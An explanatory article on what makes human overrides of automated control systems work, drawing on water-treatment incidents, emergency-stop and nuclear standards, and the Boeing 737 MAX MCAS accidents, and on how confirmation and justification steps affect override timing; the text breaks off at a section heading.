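# Human override of automated control systems: what makes it take effect, and what confirmation and justification steps do to it

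## What is an override, and how does it differ from an approval, a veto or an emergency stop?

An override is a human action that replaces, stops or reverses what an automated system is doing or has decided. Pilots override autopilots, doctors override drug-safety warnings, and warehouse planners change the order quantities that software proposes. The controller is the part of the system that senses, decides and acts without a person's command for each step. Controllers range from simple ones, such as thermostats, to complicated ones, such as autopilots.

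Design rules and laws now commonly call for people to be able to override automated systems. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, calls for automated systems to "allow for manual override". Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, where appropriate, to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state, meaning the condition in which it poses the least hazard. Much of the research examines what conditions an override needs to work, and whether extra steps, such as an "Are you sure?" prompt or a written reason, improve people's overrides or only make them less frequent.

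### A chlorine controller and its operator

Suppose one operator is on shift at a water-treatment plant, where a pump injects sodium hypochlorite, a liquid source of chlorine, into the water to kill microbes. Downstream, an instrument measures the residual, the chlorine still present in the water, and a controller compares the reading with a set point of, say, 0.5 milligrams per litre. The controller speeds the pump up when the reading falls below the set point and slows it down when the reading rises above. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Disinfection and Chlorination*, a training module for plant operators, lists this method, residual control, alongside simpler ones such as manual dosing and dosing in proportion to flow.

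Automatic control of residual chlorine depends on the controller receiving an accurate reading. In October 2018, at a Scottish reservoir with its own chlorine dosing, a scaling error caused the controller to receive a reading of zero while the instrument correctly showed 0.7 milligrams per litre. According to *Incident Assessment Glassford SR*, from Scotland's drinking-water regulator, DWQR, the controller responded by running the pumps at their permitted maximum, 90% of capacity. The supply received too much chlorine for about 18 hours, until staff on a planned visit stopped the dosing. The water company calculated that concentrations may have reached 3.5 milligrams per litre.

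### Who must act for the machine to proceed

Suppose rain has muddied the river, and the plant's software computes that the set point should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. An approval gate makes the controller wait until a person agrees, so the proposal appears on the operator's screen and the set point stays at 0.5 until the operator accepts it. A veto window gives a person a limited time to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead, so the screen shows a countdown and the set point rises after ten minutes unless the operator cancels.

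An operator can override the controller without being prompted. An operator who sees the pump racing and distrusts the reading might set the pump speed by hand. An emergency stop is a drastic kind of override, a control that halts the machine at once and, under machinery standards, keeps it halted until someone deliberately resets it. In a handover of control, responsibility for a task passes from the controller to a person, or back again. For example, if the controller loses the signal from the chlorine instrument, an alarm sounds and the operator becomes responsible for the dose.

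| Arrangement | Who must act for the machine to proceed | What happens if nobody acts | At the chlorine plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A person, by agreeing | The proposed action does not happen | The set point stays at 0.5 |
| Veto window | Nobody | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | The set point rises to 0.8 |
| Override | Nobody | The controller carries on as before | The pump keeps overdosing on a false reading |
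| Emergency stop | Nobody before the stop; afterwards, a person who resets and restarts | The machine runs on; once halted, it stays halted | Dosing continues, or stays off until someone restarts it |
| Handover of control | The person who receives control | It depends on the design: the last setting persists, or the system moves to a safe state | The pump holds its last speed, or the works shuts down |

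If the operator doesn't respond, an approval gate blocks the software's proposed action and a veto window lets it go ahead. Neither default is safe in itself. If the operator is at the far end of the site when the river turns muddy, the approval gate leaves the town with too little chlorine, and the veto window gives it too much if the software has miscalculated the dose.

Switching equipment off can also be unsafe. In August 2021 a power failure stopped the chlorine pumps at the Creagh plant, which supplies Gorey in Ireland, and Aengus Consulting's *Report on Events leading to the Water Quality Incident* found that inadequately disinfected water then entered the supply for four days. The incident left 46 people ill. The chlorine alarm was set to low priority and sent no text messages to staff, according to The Irish Times' *Water treatment incident that left 46 people ill was prolonged*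 (2022). The Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Gorey Regional Creagh PWS (Virtual) Audit Report* (2021) noted that the plant also had no automatic shutdown for when a critical alarm goes unanswered. An emergency stop that shut off only the dosing pump would create the same hazard, so to protect consumers it must also stop the flow of water.

A handover to manual control can also remove protections. After a storm damaged the control system at the Acharacle water treatment works in Scotland in January 2012, staff ran the works by hand. DWQR's *Acharacle WTW Overdose of Chlorine* reports that manual running removed the automatic shutdown for chlorine levels outside set limits. A chlorine overdose followed in February.

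Engineers often place such arrangements on a scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The version that the FAA reprints has ten levels. At the first, the system offers no help. At the next three, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At the fifth it acts if the user approves, and at the sixth it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. At levels seven to nine it acts first and then informs the user always, on request, or only if it computes a need to. At the tenth it acts without human intervention. The scale ranks how much the system does before a person has a say, and it has no level for an override. At levels seven to nine, a person can stop or reverse an action only if the designers have supplied a control for it. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises that automation should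 go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is one level below requiring approval.

### Protective overrides and safeguard bypasses

One type of override, a protective override, moves the system to a less hazardous state by stopping it, slowing it or handing over control. Another type, a safeguard bypass, switches off or gets around a protection, such as an interlock (a device that prevents a machine from running in a dangerous condition) or a drug-safety check.

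The Glassford incident included both a safeguard bypass and a protective override. The first operator to attend found that the dosing control had lost its signal, and bypassed a safeguard by asking the control centre to suppress further alarms because an instrument at the outlet was faulty and awaiting repair. Stopping the dosing the next day was the protective override.

A bypass may do no visible harm for a long time. At the Herricks works, also in Scotland, one of two chlorine pumps was dosing erratically. Staff made the good pump the regular one and disabled the automatic shutdown that would have accompanied a switch to the bad one, to avoid alarms. DWQR's *Herricks WTW Loss of Disinfection* reports that at 2:45 a.m. on 14 September 2021 an air lock kept the good pump from delivering chlorine. The pump went on running, so the controller did not switch to the spare. With the shutdown disabled,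 the works continued to pass undisinfected water into its storage tank until a later alarm stopped it at 4:42. Samples showed no microbiological failures, but the regulator called it a serious concern that staff could disable safeguards to avoid "troublesome" alarms and leave them disabled for long periods.

People still disable alarms and automatic shutdowns. At O'Brien's Bridge in County Clare, a plant that serves just under 1,000 people, EPA's *O'Briens Bridge PWS Audit Report* (2026) found that someone had disabled the alarm and shutdown for turbidity (cloudiness) and turned off the alarms on the ultraviolet disinfection unit. Turbidity exceeded the recommended limits over three weeks, but the plant did not shut down. Irish Examiner's *Unreported problem at Clare water treatment plant left people at risk* (2026) reports that the national water utility said nobody had asked it to approve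 disabling the alarms.

The same button can serve as a protective override or a bypass. Switching off the chlorine pump is protective while the pump is overdosing, but on an ordinary day, with water flowing, it removes the protection that the pump provides. A bypass can also be the right decision, since an alarm from a broken instrument protects nobody and distracts the operator. A needless protective override interrupts the service, usually in plain view, whereas a needless bypass does harm only when the hazard arrives.

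### Temporary interventions and lasting changes

An override also differs from a reconfiguration in how long it lasts. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, defined an intervention as a user's action that diverts an automated system from its predefined behaviour while it is running. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats the time limit as the defining feature. The intervention ends after a certain period or event and the automated system takes over again, whereas a reconfiguration permanently changes how the system behaves.

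Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. At level 1 of a six-level taxonomy, the driver pauses the manoeuvre until a group of small children has passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver can take over the steering for a while (level 2) or instruct the car to change direction earlier on this one occasion (level 3). At level 4 the user changes a setting to learn from the result, for instance raising an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed. Level 5 covers changes that apply to a future period, such as reducing a garden's watering for some days. Level 6 covers interventions that have side effects on other automated processes, which the user must keep in mind. A parallel set of levels applies to decisions about single cases, where the simplest intervention is to reject or delay a decision, such as a warehouse system's order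 for goods.

For the chlorine operator, level 1 might mean freezing the controller's adjustments while a technician cleans the instrument, level 2 running the pump by hand during the cleaning, and level 3 raising the set point for one stormy night. Raising it permanently would be a reconfiguration. The levels rank mental effort, mainly how much planning an intervention takes. Herrmann derived them from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions and did not test them on users. They are therefore more useful for describing interventions than for measuring effort.

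The difference between intervening and reconfiguring matters most when several people use the same machine. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to a single cup, so the next person still finds the usual settings. An operator starting a night shift needs to be able to rely on the chlorine set point in the same way. But frequent interventions of the same kind are a reason to reconfigure. If the operator raises the dose by hand in every storm, the controller's rule for storms is probably wrong.

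Herrmann contrasts this kind of intervention with the emergency stop, which people tend to avoid because restarting may be awkward and costly. Instead, they let a bad process run or find a workaround. When people switch a system off, they forget to switch it on again. Some truck drivers turn off automatic braking because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, leave it off and later cause accidents. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a preset time, then turns it back on and signals that it is active again.

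That remedy suits safeguard bypasses, because the protection comes back even if everyone forgets to restore it. It could be dangerous for a protective override. If the Glassford operators had stopped the pumps and a timer had restarted them an hour later, with the false zero still in place, the overdose would have resumed. A protective stop needs latching, which keeps an override in force until a person deliberately releases it. Herrmann concedes that designers have built only isolated examples, such as the "party mode" of a heating system, and that nobody has yet been able to test a complete intervention interface.

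### What a control does not supply

A button gives a person the means to act, but effective oversight requires more. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and proposed that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. The fourth is fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

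The first three of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions come from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, so on this view an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Later work on oversight has adopted the scheme. For example, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses the four conditions as background for designing screens for overseers. The scheme is a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting.

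An override control supplies causal power only if it works and someone can reach it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button. A control can also make little difference if nobody is close enough to use it. When chlorine dosing failed at the Alligin water treatment works in Scotland in August 2024, the first standby operator had already reached the legal limit on working hours and the second was two hours' travel away. According to DWQR's *Incident Assessment Alligin WTW*, the plant ran without dosing the whole time.

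The other three conditions, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, have to come from elsewhere. At Glassford the first operator was on site but lacked epistemic access, because the operator did not understand what the lost signal would do and had not noticed the pump speeding up. Automation can make this worse by removing the routine practice through which people learn a process, which is one of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". Lack of sleep undermines self-control, as does a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. Intentions stop fitting when, for example, a manager judges the operator mainly on keeping the water flowing.

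Experimental evidence on the link with responsibility is limited. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These results describe how people felt about their role, and do not show that a real choice would make them better at preventing crashes.

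### Two kinds of friction

Designers and employers often make an override require more effort than a single press. A confirmation step is a second action that the system requires before it carries out a command. For example, the chlorine operator selects manual dosing and must then answer an "Are you sure?" prompt. A justification requirement is a rule that a person must give a reason for overriding, on a form or to a supervisor.

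Critics argue that such steps discourage necessary overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report, and who doubt that they could explain themselves well, may let a system's output stand. Defenders answer that the steps prevent bad overrides or at least bring them to light. At Herricks, staff had discussed the inhibited shutdown with a team leader and the control centre but had not followed the formal procedure for taking critical equipment out of use. The regulator thought that following it might have made the continuing risk more visible. In EPA's *Daingean Audit* (2026), inspectors criticised another Irish plant for having no proper controls to prevent or track unauthorised changes to its alarm and shutdown settings.

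## What must happen for an override to take effect?

An override takes more than pressing a stop button. For the operator at the chlorine plant to stop an overdose, the control has to be within reach, and one action has to trigger it. The signal has to travel by a path that the controller cannot block, and the command has to take priority over the controller's own commands. The plant then has to reach a safe state and stay in it. The operator has to see that the stop worked, and restarting has to require a separate action.

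An override takes effect only if all eight of these links hold. If each held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold about 92% of the time.

Two sets of rules cover the chain in unusual detail. The first is ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). The second, for safety systems in US nuclear plants, consists of IEEE 603, a standard that federal regulation makes binding on newer plants, and Regulatory Guide 1.62, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable way to provide manual controls. The NRC put the current Revision 1 of that guide out for comment as *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008) and announced the final version in *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010). The binding edition of IEEE 603 dates from 1991. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the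 2018 edition, and a Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) timeline gave 30 October 2026 as the date for the final rule.

For waterworks, the Wisconsin Legislature requires that automatic control of chemical feeders be able to revert to manual control "when necessary", and State of Connecticut guidelines recommend that automatic dosing controls allow manual override. A plant could satisfy that wording with a manual mode that fails at several of the links. The tests below, which engineers would run with the valve to the town closed, are more demanding.

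| Link | A test at the chlorine plant |
|---|---|
| The control is within reach | Time the walk to the stop button from each place where the operator works, including at night with the mains power off |
| One action triggers it | Ask someone who has never stopped the plant to stop it, and count the actions |
| The controller cannot block the signal | Freeze the controller's computer, then press |
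| The command outranks others | Feed the controller a false reading of zero, so that it demands maximum dosing, then press |
| The plant reaches a safe state | Stop the plant at full flow and measure what reaches the outlet |
| The override holds | Let go of the button, cut the power, restore it and wait |
| The operator sees the result | Secretly disconnect the button from the pump and find out whether the operator notices that the press did nothing |
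| Restarting is separate | Release the button and check that nothing moves until someone gives a start command |

### Reaching and pressing the control

Clause 4.1.1.2 of ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available and operational at all times and in every operating mode. This matters because emergencies often arise outside normal running, during start-up, maintenance or a power failure. For nuclear plants, NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to confirm that manual controls will have power, will work in the conditions that call for them, and will be accessible in the time the operator has. A button in a room full of chlorine gas would fail the accessibility check even if the button worked. So would the controls at Alligin, where the available operator was two hours' travel away.

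ISO also requires that a single human action start the stop. Each further action takes time and gives a hurried person another chance to make a mistake. The nuclear rules are looser and call for minimising the number of separate manipulations, because a reactor's safety system consists of redundant divisions, each able to protect the plant if another fails. IEEE 603 calls for manual controls for each division, and the NRC wants no component common to redundant divisions, naming a shared actuation switch as an example. A fault in a shared switch could disable every division at once, so operators may have to press one switch per division.

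However, the nuclear rules do not let designers break the job into dozens of small steps. Some in the industry had argued that operators could start a protective action with the individual switches for each pump and valve, since that would rely on little extra equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, rejected this in the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.62 (AEC, 1973) because individual switches leave out other essential work, such as starting auxiliary systems, putting valves in the right position and doing things in the right order. A manual start at system level should do everything that the automatic start does. By the same reasoning, a stop button at the chlorine plant should also close the outlet valve, so that the operator doesn't have to remember to.

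A control that works with one press will sometimes be pressed by accident. Under ISO's approach, designers can fit a protective shroud, a mechanical guard that makes accidental presses less likely but still lets the operator use the control with a single action. An "Are you sure?" prompt also catches accidental presses, but it adds a second action, so an emergency stop that requires confirmation does not meet the single-action rule.

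### A path that the controller cannot block

Many control systems offer manual mode on the same screen as automatic mode. When the chlorine operator selects "manual" and enters a pump speed of zero, the request may go through the controller's software to the pump. If that software has frozen, the fault that makes the override necessary also prevents it from working.

The remedy in Regulatory Guide 1.62 is for manual and automatic control to share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final actuation devices (the breakers or valve drives that carry out the command) and the equipment they move. That principle dates from 1973. For digital systems, the draft revision added that manual controls should connect downstream of the system's outputs. In the chlorine plant, this would mean wiring the stop button into the pump's electrical supply, after the point where the controller's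 signal arrives.

Adding a second computer does not remove the problem if both run the same program, because a hidden software defect can disable both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when redundant units fail for one shared reason. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), written for staff who review digital systems, calls for control-room displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system. These need not be hardwired, so simple, separate software may be acceptable if it meets that condition. An applicant may also propose a different approach if the plant is as safe without these displays and controls.

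An event at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows the value of a partly separate path. Two circuit breakers in series supplied the current that held up the reactor's control rods. Opening either breaker would drop the rods and shut down the reactor, which is called a trip. On 25 February 1983, during start-up, the protection system sent a valid trip signal because of a low water level in a steam generator, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor from the control room about 30 seconds later, according to NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), or 25 seconds later, according to the plant's own *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

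The manual trip worked because it was wired differently from the automatic one. The automatic signal went only to a device in each breaker called the undervoltage trip attachment, which had stuck. The manual signal also went to a second device, a shunt trip coil, and the coils opened the breakers. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the sticking to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Manual and automatic control shared the breakers, as the guide allows, so the manual trip would also have failed if the breakers' own moving parts had jammed.

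Salem also changed how the two paths were tested. The manual trip button sent its signal to both devices, so a press could succeed without revealing that one had stuck. The NRC's bulletin told plants with such breakers to test the undervoltage function independently of the shunt trip within 24 hours, unless they had recently done so or could not test while running. A later NRC staff memorandum described the owner's plan to test the undervoltage coil every 31 days instead of 62, and the shunt trip every 7 days. The chlorine plant also needs to test its two routes separately. If the stop button both signals the controller and cuts the pump's supply, a successful test shows only that at least one route works.

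### Outranking other commands

An override signal can reach the equipment and still be displaced by the controller's command. If an operator sets the pump to zero while the controller keeps commanding 90% of capacity, as it did at Glassford, the system needs a rule for which command the pump follows. If the pump follows the most recent one, the operator's command may last only until the controller's next update, perhaps a second later.

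ISO requires the emergency stop to override all other functions and operations of the machine, in all modes, but without impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Otherwise, a worker who hit the emergency stop because a colleague was caught in a press might also disable the mechanism that opens it. The NRC's 2024 guidance sets a similar priority when several systems share equipment, with the commands needed for safety and protection always carried out first.

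Neither rule gives priority to human commands simply because a human issued them. For example, under clause 7.2 of IEEE 603, as NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2012) summarises it, manual control of the equipment that carries out protective actions must not defeat the requirement that those actions survive a single failure. So a switch that lets an operator start a safety pump by hand must not create a new way for a single fault to keep the pump off. The rules give protective overrides the highest priority and restrict safeguard bypasses. The NRC accepts administrative controls on the means of bypassing a safety function if only qualified staff have access and they first get the control room operator's permission. It expects no comparable permission for a manual trip.

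### Reaching a safe state

Clause 4.1.1.5 of ISO 13850 requires the stop to end hazardous movements and operations "in an appropriate manner", without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention. Cutting the power is the obvious way to stop a machine, and it can be the wrong one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

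| Stop category | What happens | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | A machine that stops quickly and stays put without power |
| 1 | The machine brakes or moves to a safe position under power, and then the power goes off | A heavy spinning part that would otherwise coast |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | An ordinary pause in work |

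Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as an emergency stop. Category 2 leaves the moving parts energised, so a fault or stray command could restart them.

The choice between the other two depends on what the power is doing when someone presses the button. A large grinding wheel may keep turning for minutes after losing power, but a powered motor can brake it in seconds. A magnetic chuck holds a workpiece only while its magnet works, so cutting the current could release a spinning piece of metal. ISO names magnetic chucks and braking devices as equipment that may have to keep running through an emergency stop. Some hazards remain after any kind of stop, so a hand caught in a roller would still be trapped. ANSI's *ISO 13850*, a summary from the American standards body, mentions electric shock, trapping, entanglement and burns.

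Different parts of a reactor need different safe states. Under the NRC's 2007 guidance, the functions that trip the reactor should fail in the tripped state, so that a loss of power shuts the reactor down. For many of the systems that cool or isolate it afterwards, the safe state is for the equipment to stay as it is. For example, a valve that is open to let cooling water through should stay open if a computer loses power.

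At the chlorine plant, a category 0 stop on the dosing pump alone is not enough, because the water must stop too. A better stop closes the outlet valve, then stops the water and dosing pumps together. Wisconsin's rule already requires an interlock between chemical feed pumps and the well or service pumps, which should prevent dosing into still water. Connecticut's guidelines do not accept wiring a feed pump to the well pump's motor starter as the only protection against overfeeding. They recommend adding a flow switch, since a pump motor can run while no water moves.

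Designers must also decide which section of the machinery each emergency stop button controls, which ISO calls the button's span of control. A button beside the dosing pump might stop only that pump, while one in the control room might stop the whole plant. If the two look identical, someone may press the one by the pump and believe that everything has stopped. A narrow span can leave hazardous equipment running, and a wide one can stop equipment that was protecting people. Similar questions arise for software agents that have started tasks on other computers.

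### Taking the weighing out of the decision

Clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 requires designers to build the emergency stop so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor should not have to wonder whether stopping it will drop a load on someone else or wreck the line. The designer must have considered those effects in advance and made sure that pressing the stop is always acceptable.

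This clause is why the stop category and span of control matter so much. If the chlorine plant's button stops only the dosing pump, the operator has to consider what will flow to the town next, so the design fails the clause. If the button also closes the outlet, pressing it is safe for consumers as long as a storage tank downstream holds enough water. The operator can then press it at the first doubt and work out what went wrong afterwards.

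The clause has a limit, because some processes protect people by continuing. Closing a waterworks' outlet cuts off water to hospitals and fire crews once the tank runs dry. ISO excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and whether that exclusion covers a waterworks depends on how long the stop lasts. A sensible design makes the first hour of a stop harmless, so that operators need to weigh the effects only when deciding whether to stay stopped. Where designers cannot find even a temporary safe state, as with an aeroplane in flight, the human has to weigh the effects while the hazard develops, and no stop button can satisfy the clause.

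### Holding, seeing and restarting

An override that lasts only a moment may be worse than none, because the person believes that the danger has passed. ISO therefore requires a stop to latch, so that no start command can take effect on the stopped operations until a person resets the stop by hand. When an override does not last, the automation can undo it, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where an automatic function moved the nose down again after pilots had countered it.

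The nuclear rules apply the same idea to protective actions that take several steps. Once an operator starts one, it should run to completion. Engineers use a "seal-in", a circuit that maintains the command after the operator releases the switch. Without it, releasing the switch early could leave a valve half closed or a pump without cooling water. The draft guide allows interlocks to interrupt the action to protect equipment. It also allows an operator to interrupt it deliberately under a procedure, for example after verifying that it started by mistake.

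Loss of power is a good test of whether an override holds. The NRC's 2007 guidance expects equipment to go to a predefined state when it loses power, and not to leave that state automatically when power returns. After that, only the operator or a valid safety signal should change the state. Otherwise, a chlorine pump that an operator had stopped could restart by itself after a power cut, with nobody watching.

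The operator must also find out whether the stop worked. IEEE 603 requires that the indications needed for a manual action be visible from the place where the operator takes it, and under the draft guide they should also be unambiguous. A lamp that lights when the button closes a circuit shows only that the command left the panel, not that the pump stopped. Even pump speed can mislead, as the air-locked pump at Herricks showed. The NRC prefers direct measurements as inputs to safety systems for similar reasons. A system that guards against loss of flow should normally measure flow, and a designer who uses pump speed instead must verify that it represents flow in every relevant event. For the chlorine operator, a flow meter on the dosing line is the quickest direct way to check that dosing has stopped, and the chlorine residual in the water confirms it later.

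Without such evidence, an operator can mistake a broken control for a working one. A stop button with a cut wire still moves and clicks normally, and if the hazard ends for another reason, the operator will think the button worked.

A successful override can also conceal a fault. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* reports that both breakers at the same Salem reactor had also failed to open on 22 February, three days before the failure on 25 February, and that an operator tripped the reactor by hand about 3 seconds later. Investigators concentrated on why the operator had done so and did not discover that the automatic trip had failed. The reactor was starting up again when the breakers failed for the second time. In a bulletin issued that day, the NRC still described the automatic and manual trips on 22 February as almost coincidental and could not say which had worked. A record of which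 device had opened each breaker would have exposed the fault before the restart.

Finally, releasing an emergency stop must not start the machine. Under ISO 13850, a person resets the stop by disengaging the same device, for example by twisting the button until it springs out, and the reset only makes a later start possible. The person who releases the button may not know why someone pressed it, or whether a technician is reaching into the machine, so requiring a separate start command gives someone a chance to check. ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Because anyone can release the button, a technician working inside the machine needs to isolate the power and lock it off.

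### Fitting the chain into the time available

An override can pass all eight tests and still come too late. Suppose the dosing pump starts overdosing the water, and 60 seconds later heavily overdosed water will pass the last valve the operator can close. Operators at real waterworks often have far longer (the overdose at Glassford lasted about 18 hours), so these figures are only illustrative. The operator needs 25 seconds to notice the fault, 10 to decide and 3 to press the button, and the plant needs 5 to respond.

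| Step | Seconds with no added step | With a confirmation step | With a confirmation step and a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Decision | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pressing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answering "Are you sure?" | – | 4 | 4 |
| Giving a reason on a form | – | – | 20 |
| Plant response | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 47 | 67 |
| Time left before harm at 60 seconds | 17 | 13 | 7 too late |

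In general, the override prevents the harm only if

detection + decision + action + added steps + plant response < time to harm.

Here the first, second, third and fifth terms take 43 of the 60 seconds, which leaves 17 for added steps. The form alone would take 20 and bring the total to 63, so the override would be too late even without the confirmation step. The design would work if the operator filled in the form after the plant had stopped, because it would then add nothing to the total.

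The confirmation step can make an override too late even though the typical total of 47 seconds is well inside the 60-second limit, because people vary. If a distracted operator takes 40 seconds to notice the fault, the chain takes 58 seconds without the confirmation step and 62 with it. The 4-second step turns success into failure only when the rest of the chain takes between 56 and 60 seconds, so the harm it does depends on how often that happens, which an average doesn't show. The harm is greater if the operator presses the button and turns away to the pump without seeing the prompt, because the pump keeps overdosing while the system waits for an answer.

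A design that breaks clause 4.1.1.6 can delay an override as much as a form does. For example, if the stop button shuts off the town's water and no tank covers the gap, the operator may take 30 seconds to decide instead of 10, which brings the total to 63 seconds even without a prompt or form. An alarm that cut detection from 25 seconds to 10 would bring the total with both the confirmation and the form down to 52 seconds, within the limit.

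Regulators leave much larger margins than these. The draft of Regulatory Guide 1.62 has designers who propose to rely on operators alone for a protective action in a nuclear plant consider the time available to analyse the situation and respond, normally 30 minutes unless they specifically justify less. The 2024 guidance requires evidence that any manual action an applicant relies on is feasible and reliable in the time available. The Salem operators acted within half a minute, but the NRC does not plan on people doing so routinely. Similarly, under ISO's clause 4.1.1.3 for machinery, the emergency stop complements safeguards such as guards and interlocks and must not replace them. If harm at a chlorine plant really did arrive in 60 seconds, the first protection should be an automatic shutdown on a high chlorine reading from a second instrument, with the operator's button as backup.

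## Why have overrides failed in aircraft and cars?

An override can fail even when the control is within reach and works as its designers intended. This happened on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, on an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in Japan in 1994, and in Toyota cars with push-button ignition. Each design lacked at least one of the steps needed between the use of the control and the machine's response.

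### Boeing 737 MAX: an override that lasted five seconds

An airliner's tail has two horizontal surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. When the larger one, the stabilizer, is set correctly, the aeroplane stays balanced without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. Adjusting the stabilizer is called trimming. The pilot uses the column to move the elevator, a smaller flap hinged to the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is far out of position, the pilot has to hold a constant force on the column, and in the worst case the elevator cannot counteract the stabilizer. Pilots of a 737 trim with electric thumb switches on the control wheel or by turning a large wheel beside their seats by hand.

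The 737 MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the aeroplane's two sensors was enough to activate it, even if that sensor was faulty.

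*Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019), Senate testimony by the chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), presents the board's findings on Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered with their trim switches, and about 5 seconds after they finished, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again. The crew extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

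The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with their thumb switches, but the override was temporary. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack 5 seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS started again, so the crew had to repeat the override for as long as the false reading continued.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts a nose-down command to the stabilizer, a feature called column cutout. The MAX also disabled this feature whenever MCAS was giving a command. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that a high angle of attack usually occurs because a pilot is pulling back, so column cutout would have prevented MCAS from working. But when the angle-of-attack sensor was wrong, pulling back moved only the elevator and left MCAS running.

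One override, a pair of cutout switches between the pilots, did hold. The switches disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor until someone moved them back. On earlier 737s, one switch disconnected the automatic commands and the other disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, although the checklists told pilots to use both. On the MAX, Boeing wired the two in series so that either one disconnected the motor entirely. A pilot who stopped MCAS this way also lost electric trim and had to undo the stabilizer's movement by turning the trim wheel by hand.

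The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced that problem on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS activated for 9 seconds, and the captain partly countered it. The captain fully countered a second activation, but the aeroplane was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with them using the switches. MCAS then had no effect, but the stabilizer stayed where it was, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aeroplane level.

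The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died, bringing the toll of the two accidents to 346. The crew may have restored electric power because the hand wheel was too hard to turn. The FAA attributes the high forces on the wheel in this accident to a badly positioned stabilizer combined with excessive airspeed.

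Stopping the controller did not make the aeroplane safe, because the stabilizer stayed in the hazardous position the controller had moved it to.

In November 2020 the FAA ordered new software for MCAS, which now reads both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and a pilot's use of the trim switches no longer resets it. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so the pilot can always control the aeroplane's pitch with the column alone.

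The order left the override controls largely unchanged. Many commenters on the draft wanted the separate switches of earlier 737s back, and some wanted a dedicated off switch for MCAS. The FAA replied that neither was necessary, because the new software disables MCAS after a detected failure and leaves the pilots their electric trim. Column cutout is still inactive while MCAS gives a command. A crew that uses the cutout switches still has to trim by hand. The FAA found the forces acceptable after measuring the strength of men and women of different sizes and flight-testing the wheel. The fix reduces the crew's need to override quickly and limits the damage if they don't override at all. This is probably better protection than an improved switch, but it depends on the software detecting the failures that matter.

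### China Airlines 140: an autopilot that stayed engaged

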